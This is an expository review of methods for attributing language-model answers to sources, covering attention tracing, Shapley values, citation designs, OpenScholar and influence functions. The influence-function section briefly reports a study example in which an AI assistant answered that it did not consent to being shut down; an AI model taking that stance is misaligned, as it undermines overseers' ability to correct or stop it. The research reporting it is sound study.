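Running a model dozens of times takes especially large amounts of computation when the prompt includes audio or video. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to identify the evidence from a single run. As a model writes each word, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each part of the input. OmniTrace adds up the weights from the last third of the model's layers for each passage, image, or second of audio or video. It marks a part as evidence if its total is at least 1.5 times the average for the other parts of the same type.

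High attention to part of the input doesn't prove that it influenced the answer, so Yan and colleagues replaced the parts OmniTrace scored highest with black frames, silence or blank text. They measured how much more this lowered the probability of the model's answer than hiding the same number of random parts did. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model they used to develop the method, hiding OmniTrace's choices had 77–96% of the effect of hiding those found by leave-one-out, which needed 16 to 41 extra runs per question. On documents given to MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding OmniTrace's choices had only about a quarter of the effect of hiding leave-one-out's.

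They then asked the models to cite their evidence after each sentence and compared the cited parts with those that OmniTrace chose. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave at least one valid citation in 82% of its answers about documents, but in only 38% of those about audio and 31% of those about video. Hiding the parts OmniTrace chose affected the model's answers more than hiding the same number of parts the model cited, by 3.1 times for audio and 1.7 times for documents, but there was no difference for video. Some citations weren't evidence at all, since 32 of 120 audio answers that gave a time span repeated the example span from the instructions.

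Other models' citations were sometimes better. MiniCPM-o 4.5 cited document passages and seconds of video that affected its answers more than those OmniTrace chose, but its audio citations were again worse. Citations can therefore be a fairly good guide to what a model used, but they have to be tested separately for each model and type of source.

Asking Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for citations also lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about videos, from 72.3% to 55.3%. This is direct evidence that requiring citations can reduce accuracy, but the size of the drop varied widely. MiniCPM-o 4.5 lost only 1.3 percentage points on video, falling to 75.7%, and 5.6 points on audio, falling to 70.7%. The experiment doesn't show whether the difficulty was in identifying the evidence or in keeping to a demanding format while reasoning. Both are small open models, and the task may be easier for stronger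 ones.

The parts of the input that influence a model also differ from those a person would cite. Yan and colleagues compared each method's ranking of these parts with the evidence human annotators had marked. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the parts ranked highly by leave-one-out and ContextCite had the largest overall effects on the model's answers, but these rankings matched the annotators' evidence less well than OmniTrace's did. Leave-one-out scored 0.55 for agreement on video and 0.72 on documents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testing whether removing a source changes the answer is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the source supports a claim.

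### Why duplicate sources defeat removal

Suppose a prompt includes two documents that each give Harrison's year of birth. The model gives the right year 90% of the time with either document or both, and 10% of the time with neither. Together, the documents raise accuracy by 80 percentage points. But removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there, so leave-one-out gives each document a score of zero.

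*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes this problem and contrasts leave-one-out with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. A document's Shapley value is the average amount it contributes when the documents are included one at a time, taken over every possible order. In this example, whichever document comes first contributes 80 points and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 40.

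Removing documents at random, as ContextCite does, helps with two copies but not with many. A copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing. With n copies, and a one-in-two chance of removing each, its average effect is 80/2ⁿ⁻¹ points, while its Shapley value is 80/n:

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Random removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
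| 5 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 8 |

These figures simplify ContextCite, which works with log odds instead of percentage points. But its developers also expect it to struggle when many sources contain the same information, and web searches often return pages that repeat one another. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that hiding parts of a video had small effects because neighboring seconds show much the same thing.

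Computing an exact Shapley value takes a run for every possible set of documents, which means more than a million runs for 20 documents, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate than Shapley values.

Even exact Shapley values don't show whether a claim needs both documents or either one is enough, which a reader needs to know. Suppose the model needs two documents to work out Harrison's age, and its chance of answering correctly is 90% with both and 10% with only one or neither. The Shapley values are again 40 and 40, the same as when either document is enough. The database annotations r·s (both needed) and r + s (either is enough) record this difference. Telling the two cases apart requires testing the documents together as well as separately.

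### When the model already knows the answer

Knowledge in the model's weights can hide a passage's effect in much the same way, because it acts like another copy of the passage that remains after the prompt is edited. If a model answers just as well without any documents, every method in the table scores every document zero.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* trained three models on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages before and after the training. The rankings agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The paper treats this as a failure, but a contributive method's rankings should change somewhat if the model has started to rely on its weights.

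The more serious problem is that a passage can score low either because it is irrelevant or because the model had already learned the information in it. The researchers used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the model's training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A removal test can therefore provide good evidence that a model used a passage, but a low score doesn't establish that the passage was irrelevant.

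### Training models to know less

Developers could avoid this ambiguity by building models with less stored knowledge. A prompt can tell a model to use only the supplied passages, as Khan and Bhuyan's did, but the output doesn't show whether the model did so. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, changed the training data instead. A program replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other entities with codes such as PERSON184, using the same code for a name throughout a document but not across documents. The model could still learn grammar and ways of reasoning, but it had much less opportunity to learn facts about particular entities. When someone asks the model a question, the program replaces the names in the question and the passages with codes, then puts the names back in the answer.

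Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text included the names. These are the results for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and the most training data:

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| The same kind of facts, with the information supplied | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| Google searches, with retrieved passages | 37.2 | 47.1 |
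| Share of those searches it declined to answer | 12% | 21% |

The model trained without names could recall very little but made better use of documents. It also declined to answer more often, which could inflate its score if the scoring leaves those questions out. Across all the questions, it would still lead by about 37 to 33. In another test, where the models could choose whether to search Wikipedia before answering, the share of unsupported answers to the Google questions fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

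The main drawback is the lost knowledge. Cohen and colleagues expect an ordinary model to have an advantage when a search fails or finds only poor sources. Developers also can't easily apply the method to a model they already have. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on text without names, its recall fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for a model trained that way from the start. Replacing only half of the names reduced recall to 20.9% but improved answers from supplied documents only slightly.

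The method could make some kinds of synthesis harder. The program gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different codes, so a model may not recognize that two passages concern the same person. It would also lack background knowledge that helps connect sources, such as which three films make up the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The model can still combine facts from passages that use the same name. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the claim concerned the birthplace of the actor who played Jack in *Titanic*. One piece of evidence named the actor and another gave his birthplace. The model trained without names correctly labeled the claim true, while the ordinary model labeled the evidence insufficient.

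The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 20 billion tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions. It isn't known whether the benefits would last at that scale. The experiments also scored only answers, not citations. A model with almost no stored information about Heath Ledger would have to get his name from a document, but it could still cite the wrong document.

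## Methods for citing retrieved sources, and what they cost in answer quality

A model can rely on the right document and still cite the wrong one, so accurate attribution depends heavily on how a system chooses its citations. One claim is that choosing them well makes answers worse, but the evidence so far is mixed. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered less accurately when it had to cite its evidence, while two small repairs to AI-Q raised citation recall without lowering report quality. Systems also differ in when they choose their citations, and some of these designs reduce answer quality more than others.

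### Three designs for one question

Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and a search returns document A, with his date of birth, and document B, with the release date.

The simplest method is to cite while writing. The prompt contains the question, the two labeled documents and an instruction to end each sentence with the labels of the documents that support it. The model writes that Harrison was 25, then predicts the labels just as it predicts words. This takes a single run of the model. But the model may not write both labels, and it generates them only after it has finished the sentence.

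Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have the model select its evidence before it writes. The model first copies out the useful passages, here the two dates, and a program discards any passage that it can't find word for word in the documents. The model then sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write. Finally, it writes the sentences one at a time, choosing each to maximize

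p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

where s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences written so far and Cᵢ₊₁ is the group of passages for the next one. That group also serves as the citation. If the model has put both dates in one group, the sentence about Harrison's age automatically cites both.

In the third design, the model writes its answer first, and then a search program or another model looks for documents to cite in support of each claim. This works for any text, including answers from memory, but even correct citations are post-rationalizations by design. The sentence about Harrison is difficult for this method because neither document contains the number 25. A search might find document B by the album's title, but many pages about Harrison would match his name as well as document A does.

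### Selecting the evidence first

Slobodkin and colleagues tested their method on Google's first Gemini model, which is now very old. The model answered questions and summarized groups of news articles. These results compare citing while writing with a version of their method that plans and writes the sentences in one step:

| Measure | Questions, citing while writing | Questions, evidence first | Summaries, citing while writing | Summaries, evidence first |
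|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference text | 35.2 | 38.6 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 4.7 | 4.5 | – | – |
| Sentences fully supported | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Seconds to check | 59 | 35 | 47 | 22 |

Gemini also did both tasks without citing anything, with overlap scores of 33.1 for questions and 19.0 for summaries. By that rough measure, neither way of citing made the text worse. In the human ratings, the only sign that citing made answers worse is the small drop in helpfulness.

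Support for the summaries fell by about nine points, but the two designs cited very different amounts of text. Citations made during writing covered whole documents and averaged 844 tokens per sentence, compared with 75 for the evidence-first citations. Of 109 sentences that annotators judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited passage or in the next one. The model had evidently added details from the text around its chosen passages. Even so, people checked the shorter citations much faster.

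### Recording each operation

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, also record what the system does with each piece of evidence. A planning model reads the question and the numbered sentences of the documents, then writes a short program for each sentence of the answer. The program can use four operations: extracting a sentence, paraphrasing it, compressing it, or fusing several into one. For the Harrison question, it might be

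fusion(A1, compression(B1), "give both dates")

where A1 and B1 are the source sentences with the dates. Separate calls to a language model then carry out the compression and the fusion, and the system cites A1 and B1 because the program used them. This creates the distinct steps that an ordinary language model lacks and that database provenance depends on.

The record is only as reliable as the individual steps, because the language model that performs them can add information that isn't in their inputs. An automatic check found that the outputs followed from their inputs in 95.5% of steps on one set of questions and 85.8% on another. The planner's instructions could also introduce unsourced information. If the planner worked out Harrison's age and wrote "say that he was 25", the answer would take the number from an instruction that has no citation. None of the four operations is meant for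 arithmetic, and Wan and colleagues say that complex reasoning and multi-step inference are outside the method's scope.

They compared the method with citing while writing, using GPT-4o for both. On ASQA, a set of 948 factual questions, citation F1 (which combines precision and recall) rose from 62.7 to 87.1. On LFQA, 45 questions with much longer documents, it rose from 55.4 to 94.4. The share of sentences without a citation fell from 25.8% to zero on ASQA and from 40.0% to zero on LFQA.

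Answer scores fell at the same time. On LFQA, overlap with the reference answers dropped from 39.4 to 32.3. Correct answers in different words also lose points on that measure, so Wan and colleagues tried two others. An AI judge rated the correctness of the two methods' answers at 87.5 and 86.7, a difference that could easily be chance. Two people rated 25 answers from each method and scored the new method higher, at 4.3 out of 5 versus 3.8. The apparent drop in quality on LFQA therefore seems to have come mostly from how the answers were scored.

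On ASQA, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the responses fell from 44.0% to 41.0% with GPT-4o, and from 51.8% to 46.1% with Llama 3.3 70B. The human raters saw only LFQA answers, so there may still be a small loss in quality on questions like those in ASQA.

The planner can also write a program for an answer that already exists. On LFQA, where people had marked the correct source sentences, this method identified those sentences with an F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 for asking a model to list them. Wan and colleagues describe these citations as contributive too. That description fits a program that produced the answer, but not necessarily one written afterward.

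### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the first and third designs on four datasets, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. They measured coverage, which they define as the share of the correct citations that appear in the response, and citation correctness, which is the F1 score against a list of correct citations. Their main conclusions come from the most advanced method of each type, but they also tested both designs with ordinary retrieval. Each cell gives coverage, then correctness:

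| Dataset | Advanced, during | Advanced, after | Ordinary retrieval, during | Ordinary retrieval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37%, 21% | 75%, 42% | 34%, 32% | 62%, 34% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65%, 12% | 78%, 12% | 58%, 17% | 78%, 9% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97%, 27% | 99%, 26% | 80%, 28% | 81%, 27% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27%, 94% | 74%, 77% | 70%, 77% | 75%, 67% |

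Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing the answer in most high-stakes work, and citing during writing when precision matters most. Comparing the advanced methods doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the one that cites afterwards also repeats its searches and verifies its citations. With ordinary retrieval, citing afterwards still gives higher coverage on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three of them.

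The coverage figures are hard to interpret. By the paper's definitions, coverage and recall should be almost the same, yet on FEVER the advanced method that cites during writing has a recall of 88% and a coverage of 27%. Either coverage measures something other than what the paper defines, or one of the numbers is wrong.

The tradeoff in Saxena and colleagues' study is between two qualities of the citations. The study doesn't show whether citing makes answers worse. Human raters scored "answer correctness" at 78% for citing after writing and 69% for citing during writing, but they were judging whether the cited sources backed every claim.

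### Right answers with missing citations

A low citation score can mean that the model cited badly, or that it gave a wrong answer that no document could support. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) separates the two. In its example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that answers "1960" has got the answer wrong, while a model that gives the right date but doesn't cite the document about the capital has failed only at citation.

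Their benchmark, CiteControl, gives a model about 20 documents per question and has a known answer and a known set of supporting documents, so the scoring doesn't depend on another model's judgment of entailment. These are four of the 18 models they tested, with recall calculated only over the questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | One document needed (RepliQA) | Chains of two to four facts (MuSiQue) | Two-fact questions on invented news (NeoQA) |
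|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.6% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

Synthesis makes citing harder here, even when the model gets the answer right. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer and left out those from earlier in the chain, such as the one about Kinshasa. Most did better when calculating the time between two events, as in the Harrison question, than when following a chain. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when a document contains the exact answer, models tend to cite it at the expense of the others. This bias disappears when no document contains the answer.

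Answer quality and citation quality were positively correlated across models and tasks (0.745). This is partly because stronger models do better on both and harder questions lower both, so the correlation doesn't rule out a tradeoff within a single model. But it does mean developers haven't had to choose between the two as models improved.

Buchmann and Gurevych also found a cheap way to improve citations. For each document, they combined the probability that the model would cite it, the attention the model paid to it, and how well it matched in a search:

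score = w₁ × citation probability + w₂ × attention + w₃ × search match + b

They fitted the weights on training questions and cited the highest-scoring documents. Across six models, the combination improved citation scores by at least 5% on average, relative to the models' own citations. The answer is already written when the documents are rescored, so these models' citations could improve without any loss of answer quality. The gain might be smaller in practice, because the researchers fixed the number of citations in advance, while a product would have to decide how many each sentence needs.

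### Training a model to cite

Training a model to cite sources can also make its answers less correct. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Llama 3 8B on synthetic scientific answers with citations and another on answers without them. The version trained with citations gave less correct answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that a label such as "3" has no meaning of its own for the model, so inserting it disrupts the patterns of ordinary text it learned earlier.

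A model represents every token as a list of numbers. C2-Cite gives each citation label a meaning by representing it as the average of the lists for all the words in its document. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the system compares the model's current state with every document's average and cites the closest match. Training also encourages the model to attend to recent citations as it continues.

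On the same training data, the results were:

| Question set | Citation F1, ordinary training | Citation F1, C2-Cite | Answer correctness, ordinary training | Answer correctness, C2-Cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 47.1 | 75.3 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| ELI5 | 25.8 | 54.8 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| QAMPARI | 25.6 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 13.8 |

The new design improved both scores on two of the three sets. On QAMPARI, where each question has many answers, correctness fell further, and a Llama model prompted without any citation training did better than either, at 18.6. Much of the original loss in answer quality evidently came from the way the model represented citations, but the redesign didn't remove that loss on every set.

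Yu and colleagues also ran Slobodkin and colleagues' evidence-first method on Llama 3 8B. On ASQA it scored 42.2 for citations and 18.4 for correctness, well below the 57.9 and 38.6 for prompting the model to cite as it wrote. The method has several stages, and Llama 3 8B was probably too weak to carry out all of them.

### OpenScholar and the human experts

The best case for having both generative synthesis and faithful attribution comes from *OpenScholar*, a system that answers questions about scientific literature. Asai, He and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

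OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages, and adds results from an academic search service and the web. A second model scores each passage for relevance to the question. For questions that need several papers, the system keeps the ten best passages, with at most three from any one paper.

The main model then writes a draft with citations, followed by up to three comments on how to improve it. If the model comments that material is missing, the system searches again. The model revises the draft for each comment in turn, then checks that the passages support every claim that needs a citation, and adds citations where they are missing. OpenScholar therefore cites both while writing and afterwards.

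One of its tests consists of 100 computer science questions that need several papers to answer. Experts listed what a good answer to each should contain.

| System | Answer score | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval | 46.7 | 26.1 | $0.0001 |
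| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
| PaperQA2 (an earlier research agent) | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30–2.30 |

OpenScholar raised both the answer score and the citation score over plain retrieval with either model. The two scores partly overlap, because 40% of the answer score depends on general qualities that include citations. Still, removing parts of the system lowered both, which suggests that better evidence helps a model to answer as well as to cite. Without the model that ranks passages, the GPT-4o version's answer score fell to 52.4 and its citation score to 22.9. Without the final citation check, they fell to 55.6 and 30.6.

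One result suggests that better citation can come with lower answer quality. On another set of 108 questions, an AI judge rated the answers for organization, relevance and coverage. With Llama 3.1 70B, OpenScholar had a higher citation F1 than plain retrieval (54.7 versus 41.4) but a lower rating (4.03 versus 4.24 out of 5). With GPT-4o, OpenScholar scored higher on both.

Researchers with at least three years' experience had written answers to those 108 questions, taking 56 minutes each on average. Sixteen experts compared these with the models' answers, never judging their own. They preferred the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to the human answer 70% of the time, the 8B version 51% of the time, and GPT-4o without retrieval 32% of the time.

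OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the human ones, which may have influenced the experts. The two versions in the published study averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. Asai and colleagues tested the effect of length by shortening 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words. Experts preferred the short answers or called a tie 75% of the time, close to the 77% for the full-length ones, so length doesn't explain the result for that version.

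The University of Washington's *OpenScholar matches human experts in synthesizing and citing scientific research* reports that the system cited sources as accurately as the experts did. Its citation F1 on their questions was 42.8 for the 8B version and 37.5 for the GPT-4o version. If the experts' citations are no more accurate than that, a score far below 100 doesn't necessarily mean bad scholarship. The metric scores each sentence separately, and Asai and colleagues note that it often marks a sentence as unsupported when the citation is in the sentence next to it. The experts did object that some papers OpenScholar cited were outdated or less representative than others in the field.

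GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024 and are far behind today's models, so beating them is weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4o's score of nearly zero when used alone is an especially poor guide, because the model had to name papers from memory and invented most of them. GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, cited 87% to 100% of the necessary documents in the CiteControl results above, though it had only about 20 documents to choose from. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), from the institute that helped build OpenScholar, explains that the computer science questions have since become a new benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. Scores on it aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

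### Which costs remain

Later work removed or explained away much of the apparent loss in answer quality. C2-Cite reversed the loss on two question sets by changing how the model represents citations, and human raters found no loss in GenerationPrograms' long answers. The losses on short factual questions and on questions with many answers are smaller and still unexplained. Current leading models might not show these losses, since the evidence comes from much weaker models.

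Extra computation and delay are more persistent problems. GenerationPrograms took 12.7 seconds per LFQA question, compared with 3.7 for citing while writing. Generating five ordinary answers and keeping the one with the best citations took 30 seconds and still gave worse citations than GenerationPrograms. Slobodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower too, because each stage needs its own call to the model. Adding citations afterwards isn't reliably faster than citing while writing. On REASONS, with ordinary retrieval, Saxena and colleagues found that it took 10.1 seconds, compared with 4.1 for citing while writing. OpenScholar's extra searches and revisions made GPT-4o five times as expensive per question as it was with plain retrieval.

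Developers can reduce the cost of each answer by doing some of this work in training. OpenScholar's 8B model was trained on answers that a larger model produced with the full process, and it matched PaperQA2's citation score for a hundredth of the price or less. C2-Cite generates its answer and citations in a single pass. Five cents and a few seconds per answer are trivial for a literature review, but they matter for a search engine that answers millions of questions a day.

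The evidence-first and program-based designs keep a clear record of sources because each sentence is supposed to contain only what its selected sources state. This also restricts what a system can write. For example, a scientist who asks why two studies disagree may want an inference that neither study makes. A system that allows such inferences has to record its reasoning as well as its sources.

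## What influence functions show about the training documents behind an answer

A program can label the documents it retrieves, but a model's weights don't record which documents shaped them. Retraining the model without a document would measure that document's leave-one-out effect, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much compute. Random variation between training runs can also hide the effect of a single document. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of a small model to measure the effects of 50 removals.

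Influence functions use a formula to estimate a training document's effect on an answer, so the model has to be trained only once. Theory leaves open whether a typical answer depends on a few documents or very many, and influence functions are the main source of evidence on this question.

### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over n training examples. For each example z, the gradient ∇L(z, θ) is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives how quickly the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. Each example therefore pulls the parameters in its own direction. At the best setting, θ*, the pulls cancel out:

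(1/n) · [∇L(z₁, θ*) + … + ∇L(zₙ, θ*)] = 0

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The pulls no longer cancel, and the parameters shift until they do. The size of the shift depends on how sharply the average loss curves. The Hessian, H, is a table of these curvatures with one row and one column for each parameter. For a small ε, the new balance requires

H · (shift in θ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

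and therefore

shift in θ = −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Each example has weight 1/n in the original average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. This makes the shift (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The last step is to convert the shift into a change in the answer. Let q be a question together with the model's answer. The loss on q is low when the model finds that answer likely. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of this loss gives the influence formula:

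change in L(q) when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the answer less likely, so z supported it.

A model with one parameter is enough to check the formula. Suppose its parameter θ predicts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss ½(z − θ)² on each number z. The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is then 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that dropping 10 will shift the mean by −6/4 = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

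The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature from before the removal. The three remaining numbers supply only three-quarters of that curvature, so the true shift is −1.5 divided by ¾, or −2. The error shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. If each number appeared 1,000 times, dropping a single 10 would shift the mean by −0.0015004, and the formula would give −0.0015.

The final step adds another error. Suppose the query is the number 2. Dropping 10 reduces the loss on it from 2 to 0. The gradient of the query's loss is 4 − 2 = 2, so the formula predicts a change of 2 × (−1.5) = −3, which would make the loss negative. The formula approximates the loss curve with a straight line, which is accurate only for small shifts.

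### Approximations for large models

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which no computer can store. Researchers use three main shortcuts.

The simplest method, gradient similarity, compares the gradient of a training document directly with that of the answer, ignoring curvature. The document scores highly if learning from it would push the parameters in much the same direction as learning the answer.

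*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adapted EK-FAC to language models. The method treats each layer of the network separately and assumes that a layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. Two small tables can then approximate the layer's full curvature table. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables have a million each. K-FAC is the same method without a final correction to the curvatures.

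*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. TrackStar then estimates curvature from how these compressed gradients vary, and gives less weight to directions that many queries share, such as those reflecting a question template's wording. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length, because long passages would otherwise dominate the results. The scaled scores can rank documents, but they no longer estimate the size of each document's effect. Storing the compressed gradients for 365 million passages took 87 terabytes.

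Even an exact calculation would have a problem, because large networks break the assumptions behind the formula. The derivation assumes that the parameters have one best setting and that training has reached it. A large network has many settings that fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and at the stopping point the curvature can be negative in some directions.

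The usual remedy is to replace H with a related table, G, that has no negative curvatures, and to add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of a layer's average curvature, which would change the estimate in the example of the mean from −1.5 to −1.36.

With these changes, the formula estimates how the finished model would shift if it learned from a document while staying close to its current weights and predictions. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC's estimates of that shift on models of up to 810 million parameters, and it did about as well as a much slower standard method. They didn't test it against retraining, and they expected influence functions to miss larger reorganizations that happen during training.

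### More abstract influences in larger models

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one test, an AI assistant had answered that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages only shared words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

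The same change appeared with an arithmetic question about a girl who sold hair clips to her friends. One of the top passages for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that secured an elevator. The second-ranked passage for the largest model was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group.

For simple facts, however, the top 100 passages often contained the information needed for the answer at every model size. But passages had a substantial influence only if words related to the question came before words related to the answer. By this pattern, a page with the sentence "George Washington was the first President of the United States" would have little influence on a model completing "The first President of the United States was", although the page fully supports the answer.

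Influence was also spread over many passages. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means that it would raise the probability by about 10%. For the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted from the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from the combined effect of many passages.

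The influence was spread very unevenly, however. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that the true concentration is higher. But 1% of 5 million passages is 50,000, far too many to cite. The search covered only a fraction of the training data, so it probably missed some passages more influential than any it found.

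### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by searching all of their model's training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and chose 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. For each fact, they ranked every passage with TrackStar and with BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model.

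They then tested whether the top passages stated the fact and whether those passages changed the answer. For the second test, they trained the finished model for one extra step on each of the top ten passages and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | A top-ten passage states the fact | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% of facts | +0.83% |
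| TrackStar | 51.5% of facts | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that support an answer, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that change it. Chang and colleagues also tested Wikipedia sentences that a dataset lists as stating each fact. These raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose from the same collection. This is direct evidence that corroborative and contributive attribution identify different documents.

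Many of the influential passages gave the model a basis for guessing. When the model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, the most influential passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. None of these passages would be an acceptable citation, though a model could plausibly have used all of them.

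The extra training step measures which passages would change the finished model now, and these may not be the ones it originally learned the fact from. A model that learned a common fact early in training has little left to learn from another page that repeats it. The test may also favor TrackStar, since a training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient and TrackStar compares gradients. That can't fully explain TrackStar's result, because a cruder method that also compares gradients, but doesn't scale them to the same length, changed the probability by only 0.04%.

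The gap between the two kinds of attribution may narrow in better models. As Chang and colleagues increased the number of parameters and the amount of training, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that stated the fact. Their largest model still answered only 32.4% of the full set of factual questions correctly, so it often had to guess. A model that knows more should rely less on what it learned about people with similar names.

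### Facts and procedures

The results so far mostly concern facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compares factual recall with reasoning, which is closer to synthesis. Two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. The researchers then used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

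The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% of the time for the 35-billion-parameter model. The larger model's questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even counting cases where the separate steps were in separate documents.

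For reasoning questions, the influential documents usually demonstrated a method. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to another.

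If a model works out from memory that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, the documents from which it learned to subtract dates may have contributed to the answer, along with those that gave the dates. A contributive record would then include a page of arithmetic exercises, which wouldn't help a reader check Harrison's age.

The 5 million documents contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the models' training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on a few rare documents that contained the answers but were missing from the sample. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents were clearly relevant and because some answers were in the sample but ranked low. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained one of the reasoning steps but ranked outside the top 500. It would also be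 surprising if models needed rare documents to subtract small numbers.

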